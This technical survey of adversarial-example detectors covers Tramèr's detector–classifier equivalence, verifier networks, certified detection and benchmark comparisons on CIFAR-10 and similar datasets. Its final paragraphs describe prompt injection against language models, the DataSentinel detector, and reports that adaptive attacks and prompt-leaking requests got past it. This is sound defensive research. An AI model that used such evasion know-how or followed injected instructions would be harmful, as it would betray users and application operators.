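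Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits only 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the message is invalid, so the receiver can detect the error. Picking the nearest valid message restores the original only if noise flipped a single digit. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

### A robust classifier gives a robust detector

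The converse turns a classifier h that is robust at ε/2 into a system g that is robust at ε. Given an input x̂, g searches for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that h labels differently. If g finds one, it rejects x̂; otherwise, it returns h's label for x̂.

If h is robust at ε/2 on a clean image x with label y, then h labels every point within ε/2 of x as y, so g accepts x and labels it correctly. Suppose an attacker moves x to x̂, up to ε away. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so h labels it y. If h gives x̂ a wrong label, the halfway point is a neighbour of x̂ with a different label, and g rejects x̂.

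Tramèr states this result for any distance metric, but the proof requires a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists under L∞ or L2 distance.

The two directions differ in how much accuracy they lose on clean images. This g also rejects any clean image within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. If the classifier is right on 92% of clean images and 79% of attacked ones, the resulting system answers only 79% of clean images correctly.

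The factor of two is consistent with how far apart the classes must be. A robust classifier at ε/2 and a detector at ε both require classes more than ε apart.

### Data and computing time

Both constructions reuse a trained network without further training, so data sufficient to train the detector are also sufficient for the classifier built from it. Results on how much data robust classification needs therefore also apply to detectors, at half the perturbation limit. Tramèr's example is a proof that, for certain tasks, no classifier can be both highly accurate on clean inputs and robust.

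Using a detector to build a robust classifier can take far too much computing time, because it requires a search through the images near each input. With a limit of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take nine levels, so there are up to 9^3072 images to check, a number with 2,932 digits. A gradient search such as PGD is fast but may miss the right image. Some proofs show that robust classification takes impractical amounts of computing on certain artificial problems. They don't carry over to detectors, because a fast detector would imply only a slow classifier, which those proofs don't rule out.

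The amount of data needed depends partly on how much room there is between the classes. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied classes that a flat boundary can separate with at least ε to spare on each side. Let p be the number of input values and n the number of training examples. In some of these problems, the robust error of any learning method is at least of order p/n, while a standard method's ordinary error falls like 1/n regardless of p. Keeping the full distance ε from both classes requires placing the boundary exactly, and only examples near the edge of each class show where it should go. If the boundary has extra room γ beyond ε, the dependence on p disappears, and robust error falls in proportion to 1/(γ²n). The classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart to leave plenty of extra room, but a flat boundary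 doesn't separate them, so this last result doesn't directly apply.

For more general classifiers, theorists measure the flexibility of a family by its VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. A 2019 result showed that for some families with v = 1, every method that outputs a single member of the family can fail. This includes minimising robust error on the training set, which adversarial training does approximately. The same work gave a method that succeeds, but its guarantee required an amount of data exponential in v.

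Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced this to an amount proportional to v, provided some member of the family has no robust errors. The method draws many random samples from the training data, minimises robust error on each, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Suppose three classifiers each mislabel only one altered version of a dog photograph, and no two mislabel the same version. An attacker can fool any one of them, but at least two are right on every version, so the vote is correct. Montasser also proved that for some families the number of separate training runs must grow exponentially with v.

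Training a classifier with Montasser's method at ε/2 and then applying Tramèr's second construction gives a detector for limit ε without needing more data. This result is still theoretical, because the VC dimension of a network with millions of parameters is so large that the bound gives no useful figure for 50,000 photographs, and because PGD only approximates the minimisation that the proof assumes.

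Practical results also suggest that a lack of data is part of the difficulty. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy for the most robust training methods they tried. Tramèr notes that adversarially trained networks can label every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly and still fail on many new ones. Because these networks already fit their training data, more computing time on the same images wouldn't obviously help.

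Tramèr argues from the theorem that if a detector implies a classifier far better than any known one, either its designers have made a breakthrough without noticing or their test was too weak. Tramèr considers the implied classifier's slowness a weak defense of the detector's results, because nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust.

That view has become harder to hold since 2022. On RobustBench, the WideResNet-70-16 network had a robust accuracy of 57.1% in a 2020 entry and 70.7% in a 2023 entry, both at 8/255 and both without photographs from outside CIFAR-10. The later version trained on 50 million synthetic images, so computing had to some extent replaced data. However, that computing was used for training, while the classifier in Tramèr's proof uses computing for a search at test time. The returns are also diminishing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate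 that matching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. A claim that implies a jump of 20 or 30 points still deserves suspicion.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Each detector's robust accuracy at its claimed limit went up against that of the best classifier at half the limit. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier better than any that existed. Five of the detectors are familiar from earlier in this report:

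| Detector | Dataset and limit | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

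Most of these claims are based on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, which is probably the main reason the claims are too high. Failing the test is a reason to doubt a claim, but passing it is no evidence that the detector works. The claim by Roth and colleagues passed easily, yet a stronger attack later evaded their detector every time.

The entry of 90% for Yin and colleagues under an L2 limit of 1.7 is hard to reconcile with the group's own earlier attack, which brought the complete system down to 55% under an L∞ limit of 8/255. The L2 limit allows nearly every perturbation that the L∞ limit allows, and many others.

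The 55% figure would have passed Tramèr's test because it implies a classifier with 55% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% of the best classifier at the time. Comparing the figure with known results would not have revealed that it came from a weak attack.

The second theorem shows how much better a detector could be. It implies that we can convert the classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 into a slow system with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. The per-class detectors reach 37% under the stronger attack, less than half of that.

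### How robust classifiers have improved

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for changes of up to 8/255 had an accuracy of 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% under attack. The best comparable entry from 2021 had 66.1% under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the 2026 network on 300 million synthetic images. They project that robust accuracy will level off near 90% regardless of added compute, which is about human accuracy on the same attacked images.

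These gains don't make the suspicious claims credible. Two other detectors in Tramèr's survey have claimed robust accuracies of 81% at 20/255 and 80% at 26/255, which would imply classifiers with the same accuracies at 10/255 and 13/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit grows, so no classifier on the leaderboard can exceed 73.7% at either limit.

The same reasoning applies to the 90% in the entry for Yin and colleagues, which implies a classifier that is 90% accurate under attack at an L2 limit of 0.85. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) set a record of 84.9% at the easier limit of 0.5.

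The per-class detectors' standing against ordinary robust classifiers has changed. At the same limit of 8/255, the leading classifier has almost exactly twice their robust accuracy, even though it has to label every input. Some of that gap comes from bigger networks and synthetic images, which the 2019 detectors didn't have.

### Adding rejection to a robust classifier

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, turned Tramèr's second construction into a practical defence by replacing the exhaustive search with PGD. They adversarially train a single classifier, run PGD within a small radius of each input to look for an image that the classifier labels differently, and reject the input if they find one. Earlier detectors also treated closeness to a decision boundary as a sign of attack, but they used ordinary classifiers, whose boundaries pass very close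 to clean images too.

An attacker now has to get the image into the wrong region and far enough from the boundary that the search finds nothing. Palumbo and colleagues designed an attack for this that adds a term to the usual classification loss, rewarding distance from the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, it cut robust accuracy to 45.8%, while AutoAttack, which doesn't take rejection into account, cut it only to 59.2%.

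They then checked whether rejection doubles the limit that a classifier can withstand, as the theorem predicts:

| Network and dataset | Classifier alone at 8/255 | Classifier alone at 4/255 | With rejection at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

The last two columns agree almost exactly, but that may be partly luck, since adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with rejection had robust accuracies of 45.8% and 63.4% in the paper's other tests. The defence also has no guarantee, because the system can accept an attacked image if its PGD search misses a neighbour with a different label, and an attacker can look for images where that happens. Still, a small ResNet-20 with this kind of rejection did much better than the ten per-class detectors.

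Their full method adds transduction, which means retraining the system on the inputs it has to label, including the attacked ones. With a WideResNet-28-10, it reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than any classifier on the leaderboard. But the system has to retrain for every new batch, and Palumbo and colleagues recommend it only when answers aren't needed immediately and batches are about as large as the training set. Tramèr's theorems concern a fixed system, so they don't cover one that retrains.

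Part of the theoretical case for transduction has also weakened. When Palumbo and colleagues presented their method as needing data proportional to the VC dimension, the known bound for ordinary robust learning was exponential. Montasser's result gives ordinary robust learning the same proportional rate. Transduction with rejection keeps one advantage, because its error bound requires only that some classifier be robust at two thirds of the limit, while ordinary robust learning requires one that is robust at the full limit. Under that weaker condition, however, the method may fail to find a suitable classifier.

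Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, combine the classifier's confidence with a corrected version of it to decide which inputs to reject. They too propose rejection as a complement to robust training, arguing that even the best adversarially trained classifiers were not accurate enough for practical use.

### Detectors with proofs

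A certified detector comes with a proof that no attack within the limit can succeed on a given image, so a better attack can't lower its score. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) built one in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection* by giving a classifier an extra class for attacked inputs. Grosse and colleagues had already added such a class, but without a proof.

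Their proofs use interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with a range from ε below the original to ε above it. At each layer, the method calculates the lowest and highest values that could result. If the final ranges show that either the true class or the extra class always outscores every wrong class, every version of the image within the pixel ranges is safe. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so the network has to learn to keep them narrow, which makes it less accurate on clean images.

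Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) describe the training loss in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* as the sum of three parts: the ordinary loss on clean images, the worst-case loss when only the true label counts as correct, and the worst-case loss when the extra detection class also counts as correct. They extended the method to several detection classes, but training at first sent nearly all attacked images to a few of them, so they added a term that spreads the images more evenly.

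Tramèr compared the 2021 detector with a certified classifier from 2020 at half the limit:

| Detector's limit on CIFAR-10 | Detector's clean accuracy | Detector's provable robust accuracy | Classifier's provable robust accuracy at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 36.4% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 33.6% | 32.1% | 33% |

The last two columns are within three points of each other, which fits the theorem well, but Tramèr warns against reading too much into this match. Slow methods do help with certification, because in principle a computer could prove a network robust by checking every altered image one at a time. Certification also comes with a large loss of accuracy. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets about 95% of clean images right, more than twice as many as this detector.

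Baharlouei and colleagues, like Sheikholeslami and colleagues, train a special network. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds certified detection of L2 attacks to an existing network. The detector uses the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes, so an input change of length ε can move the margin by at most cLε, where c is a fixed number. Since the wrong class starts behind the correct one, it can lead by at most cLε after the attack. Rejecting every input with a margin of cLε or less therefore stops every successful attack of length ε or less, whatever method produced it.

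But L is either unknown or far too large to be useful. For networks designed to have L = 1, Zhang and colleagues get a full guarantee. For ordinary networks, using the provable value of L would mean rejecting almost every input, so they estimate L near each input by comparing the input with a slightly altered copy. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every attack in the tests, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of them, which leaves an attacker free to look for cases the proof doesn't cover.

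Even with the estimate, one of the detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images at an L2 limit of 0.5. Adversarially training the same network beforehand reduced that to 32.2%, and the detector still rejected at least 99% of attacks. Robust training made the detector usable by moving clean images away from the decision boundary, as Tramèr's second construction requires.

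## A second classifier as verifier

Palumbo and colleagues used one robust classifier both to label images and to decide which ones to reject. Vashagh and Razavi-Far split these jobs between two networks. An ordinary classifier f supplies the label, and a second network, the verifier g, estimates how well that label fits the image. The verifier starts as a copy of f and then goes through adversarial training, while f stays unchanged. The system therefore keeps the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on clean images, apart from those it rejects.

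### The rejection rule

The verifier has one output per class, with softmax probabilities π_g. The system takes the probability that g gives to the class f predicted and turns it into an anomaly score:

$$A(x)=1-\pi_g\big(f(x)\mid x\big).$$

It rejects x if A(x) reaches the threshold for the predicted class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the threshold for "cat" by taking held-out clean images that f labels "cat" and finding the score that 95% of them fall below. Each class then has a false alarm rate near 5%.

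Suppose an attacked image of a truck is labeled "automobile", and the threshold for that label is 0.80 (the numbers are invented). If the verifier gives "truck" 0.70 and "automobile" 0.15, the score is 0.85 and the system rejects the image. If it gives "truck" 0.60 and "automobile" 0.30, the score is 0.70 and the system accepts the image as an automobile, even though the verifier still gives "truck" the higher probability.

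Rejecting every image on which the two networks disagree would stop this attack but cause too many false alarms. On clean CIFAR-10 images, f is right 93.4% of the time and g 85.7%, so they must disagree on at least 7.7% of images. The system rejects only about 5.6%, so it must accept some on which they disagree. An attacker only has to get the verifier to give the wrong class a modest probability, not the highest one.

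### The training examples

For a training image with true label y, the method picks a wrong class r and runs PGD to find an altered image u, within 8/255 of the original, that minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(u),r)-\mathrm{CE}(g(u),y)+0.05\,G(u,r).$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when a network gives the stated class a high probability. The first term pushes the base classifier towards the wrong label, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct one. The third term, G, favours images whose activations in the inner layers of f resemble those of a clean image from class r.

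To compute G, Vashagh and Razavi-Far build an "activation signature" for each class:

1. Record the outputs of late layers of f for clean images of the class, and for attacked images that f wrongly assigns to it.
2. Select up to 256 of these values that best distinguish the two groups.
3. Store the median and typical spread of each value over the clean images.

An image's distance from the signature is its average deviation from the medians, measured in units of the spread. Deviations below one unit count as half their square, and larger ones count as their size minus one half. If a value has a median of 2.0 and a spread of 0.5, an output of 3.0 is two units away and counts as 1.5, while an output of 2.25 is half a unit away and counts as 0.125. G penalises an image if its distance, or the gap between that distance and its distance from the nearest other signature, is unusual for clean images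 that f assigns to class r. The signatures serve only to make harder training examples, and the finished system doesn't use them.

### The loss

Write x̃ for the attacked version of x. The verifier's training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(g(x),y)+1.5\,\mathrm{CE}(g(\tilde x),y)+0.5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_f(x)\,\|\,\pi_g(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards predicting the true label from the clean image, and the second rewards predicting it from the attacked image. Both use label smoothing, which slightly softens the target so that the verifier isn't rewarded for complete certainty. The last term, known as distillation, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' probabilities on the clean image, and it keeps the verifier's behaviour on clean images close to that of f.

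Vashagh and Razavi-Far train the verifier for 20 passes over the data. After each pass, they measure its accuracy on separate development images, both clean and attacked, and they keep the version with the best average. Yin and colleagues instead used the test images for this choice on CIFAR-10.

### Compared with one detector per class

Each per-class detector makes a yes-or-no decision about its own class, and the dog detector never trains on altered images of dogs. The verifier must label those images "dog". Because its probabilities sum to 1, giving "dog" a high probability also keeps the probability of "cat" low. This is close to ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, except that the training attacks must also fool f.

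A verifier can't always recover the true label. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn any MNIST digit into the same grey square. The best a verifier could do with that square is spread its probability over all ten digits, but the predicted digit would then get little probability, which could still lead to rejection.

The system takes about as long to run as integrated detection, but it stores two networks instead of the eleven that integrated detection needs on CIFAR-10. The training attack also takes less computation. It runs seven PGD steps through two networks, which is 14 gradient computations per image, while the per-class detectors needed about 40 for each image in a batch at the same limit.

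### Results on three datasets

The main tests used 18-layer networks and three random seeds. For each test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far collected 1,000 attacked images that f assigned to the attacker's chosen class, 100 for each class. All the attacks took the verifier into account.

| Dataset | Attack | AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 0.79 | 38.8% | 57.2% |
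| CIFAR-10 | L2, 3.0 | 0.65 | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 0.81 | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN | L2, 3.0 | 0.72 | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 0.80 | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10 | L2, 3.0 | 0.88 | 62.0% | 37.6% |

The bypass rates don't quite add up to 100% with the rates in the previous column because they use the per-class thresholds, which reject slightly more than 5% of clean images. At a stricter false alarm rate of 1%, the verifier detected 21.5% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

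Two other L∞ attacks that were not used in training gave AUCs within 0.004 of the PGD result on every dataset. One was APGD, which is PGD with an adaptive step size. The other refined AutoAttack's images with 80 steps of PGD against the verifier. All three attacks follow gradients through the same two networks within the same limit, so the agreement mainly suggests that further optimization would have strengthened the PGD attack only slightly. It is weaker evidence that the verifier can handle other kinds of attack.

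For comparison, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four detectors that derive a score from the base classifier alone. The scores were the classifier's highest class probability, an energy computed from all its logits, the Mahalanobis distance of its inner features from their class averages, and the output of a logistic regression on its activations. On CIFAR-10, each detector accepted at least 98% of successful attacks, and none had an AUC above 0.03, which means they nearly always scored an attacked image as more normal than a clean one.

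Those are weak baselines. A more informative one would be a single adversarially trained classifier that rejects inputs when its confidence is low. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tested several such classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that the ones with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack were not the best at ranking their own errors as uncertain. A separate verifier might therefore still help, but we can't tell how much without a direct comparison.

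### What the bypass rate leaves out

Counting only attacks that fool the base classifier makes little difference here, because f is undefended and between 96% and 100% of attacks fooled it. It could matter a lot with a robust base classifier. If only 40% of attacks fooled the classifier and the verifier accepted half of those, the bypass rate would be 50%, but only 20% of all attacks would succeed.

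On CIFAR-10, PGD defeats the whole system on 55% to 57% of the images that f labels correctly when clean. After subtracting the classifier's clean errors and allowing for false alarms, the estimated robust accuracy with detection is roughly 34% to 42% of all images.

That is far higher than the 11% for integrated detection with per-class detectors, but the verifier faced attacks aimed at one preassigned class at a time, whereas the attack by Tramèr and colleagues could use any of the nine wrong classes. Giving the attacker the same freedom against the verifier would lower its figure, possibly by a lot.

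### Which parts of the training matter

Nearly all of the verifier's protection comes from adversarial training. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the full verifier had an AUC of 0.817 and a bypass rate of 53.8%. When attacked images were removed from its training data, the AUC fell to 0.010 and the bypass rate rose to 99.8%. An ordinary classifier used as a verifier therefore provides almost no protection against an attacker who can fool both networks together.

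The activation signatures made detection worse. Without them, the AUC under PGD rose from 0.79 to 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.81 to 0.86 on SVHN, and the CIFAR-10 bypass rate fell from 57% to 51%. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images, mostly on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 run with a 121-layer network showed the same pattern, though with only one seed.

One likely reason is that the signature term weakens the training attack on g. PGD has only seven steps to cause errors in both f and g and match the inner activations of another class, so it is probably less effective against g than it could be. Weaker training attacks usually produce a network that is more accurate on clean images and less robust. If that is the explanation, the signatures are a complicated way to weaken the attack, and a smaller weight on the attacked images might have a similar effect.

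Removing distillation left the AUC about the same but lowered the verifier's clean accuracy.

### Why the L2 results differ so much

The verifier trained only on L∞ attacks, and about 95% of successful L2 attacks got past it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The L2 attacks were also allowed much larger changes, so this result does not by itself show that protection against one norm fails to carry over to another. On these two datasets, no change within the L∞ limit has an L2 length above 1.74. The L2 limit was 3.0, which permits all of those changes and many larger ones, and is equivalent to changing every value by about 14 levels out of 255.

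The limit is also large by other standards. Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained their CIFAR-10 network at an L2 limit of 0.5, and attacks needed an average change of 1.5 to evade the per-class detectors.

Image size probably explains much of the better result on STL-10. *GraphRectify* notes that the original STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels. The verifier system took 1.4 milliseconds per STL-10 image and 0.36 per CIFAR-10 image, which suggests that it used the larger size. At that size, an L2 length of 3.0 equals changing every value by fewer than 5 levels, while the L∞ limit allows L2 lengths of up to 5.2. The L2 attack on STL-10 may therefore have been weaker than the L∞ attack, which would fit its lower bypass rate (38% against 51%).

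So the tests don't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the budget. A fairer comparison on CIFAR-10 would use an L2 limit well below 1.74. The results do show that the verifier has learned to recognize the true class under small changes of the kind it trained on, rather than a general difference between attacked and clean images. A large enough change of another kind fools it.

Under the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, an attacked image looked more suspicious than a clean one in 65% of pairs, yet only 2.7% of attacked images were among the most suspicious 5%. An attack that stops soon after the image's score falls below the threshold would produce this unusual pattern, because it makes the image look little more normal than evading detection requires. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest training against several norms at once.

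### Moving a detector to a new classifier

Once training ends, the verifier reads only the image. For detectors tied to a classifier's inner layers, the same two researchers propose in *GraphRectify* a way to keep most of the detector when the owner replaces the classifier:

1. Take features from four stages of the old classifier and compress each into a list of 128 numbers.
2. Compare the four lists, and let each absorb information from the lists it resembles. This is the job of a small graph network.
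3. Compute a detection score from the result.
4. For the new classifier, keep the graph network and the scoring step unchanged. Train new compression layers, plus small correctors that shift each number by at most 0.1, using the old classifier's features for the same image as a guide.

The old classifier still has to run on every image, so the method saves training at the cost of running time.

The adapted detector had an average AUC of 0.877 across three datasets, three pairs of networks, five amounts of training data and four attacks that took the detector into account. A detector trained from scratch on the new classifier averaged 0.840, and the old detector without adaptation averaged 0.299, which is worse than guessing. Adaptation without the correctors, or with correctors without access to the old classifier's features, averaged 0.819. With only 1% of the training data, training from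 scratch was better than adaptation (0.789 against 0.764).

These AUCs are probably too high as measures of robustness. The detector was trained on attacks that target only the classifier, and such training had not protected earlier detectors from adaptive attacks. The AUC also rises with the number of attack steps, from 0.836 for single-step FGSM to 0.874 for 20-step PGD and 0.912 for a 100-step attack. A longer attack should do at least as well as a single step, so the longer ones were missing images that evade the detector. The attacks' loss gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, and the classifier term keeps growing after the label has changed. Much of the optimization may therefore have gone into increasing that term.

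In the verifier tests, the logistic regression on an ordinary classifier's activations had an AUC of 0.03 at the same L∞ limit, which is another reason for doubt.

A similar discrepancy affects *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far. Its detector compares an image with many general text descriptions and looks for unusual patterns of similarity. Its mean AUC was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10 under attacks that took the detector into account. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.74 under PGD in that study's CIFAR-10 test, but only 0.006 in the verifier's test. The underlying networks differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the attacks also differed greatly in strength. The verifier and the vision-language detector both scored 0.79 on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't show that they are equally robust.

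### Other recent detectors

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) train a detector only on clean images. It learns how a classifier's layers normally relate to one another and rejects images that break the pattern. On CIFAR-10, it had AUCs of 0.95 or more against attacks not designed to evade it. When a PGD attack at 8/255 targeted the classifier and detector together, the system withstood 21% to 23% of attacks on images the classifier had labelled correctly, with a 5% false alarm rate. The share withstood fell as the attack put more weight on evading the detector, up to the highest weight tested, so a higher weight might lower it further.

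When Yun and colleagues put the same detector on an adversarially trained classifier, the figure rose to 93%. This is hard to believe, because the robust networks that Palumbo and colleagues equipped with rejection got about 60% of images right at this limit. Yun and colleagues leave out images that the classifier mislabels even before an attack, but this difference in measurement is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 30 points, and a weak attack is the more likely explanation.

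Researchers also use adversarial training to build detectors for unfamiliar images. Such a detector must reject, say, a house number shown to an animal classifier, even after an attacker has altered the image to look normal. *HALO* (2025) compares training with one-sided and two-sided attacks in a two-dimensional example. Training with attacks on only normal data or only unfamiliar data gave resistance to just that type of attack, while training with both types gave resistance to both. *RODEO* (2025) uses two-sided training with an extra class for generated outliers, and tests the detector by attacking its score in both directions.

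*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page. Liu and colleagues train a detection model to be easy to hijack. They ask it to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text that follows, and treat failure to do so as a sign of hidden instructions. Training alternates between improving the injected text and improving the detection model, as in adversarial training for images. The detector missed at most 7% of existing attacks, with almost no false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that it performs worse when the injected task is the same as the original one, because the injection then amounts to an adversarial example.

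*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports stronger tests of DataSentinel, in which adaptive attacks got past it in every case tried. The detector also failed to generalise to a related attack, in which the user tries to make an application reveal its hidden instructions. It caught only 38% of such requests in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026).
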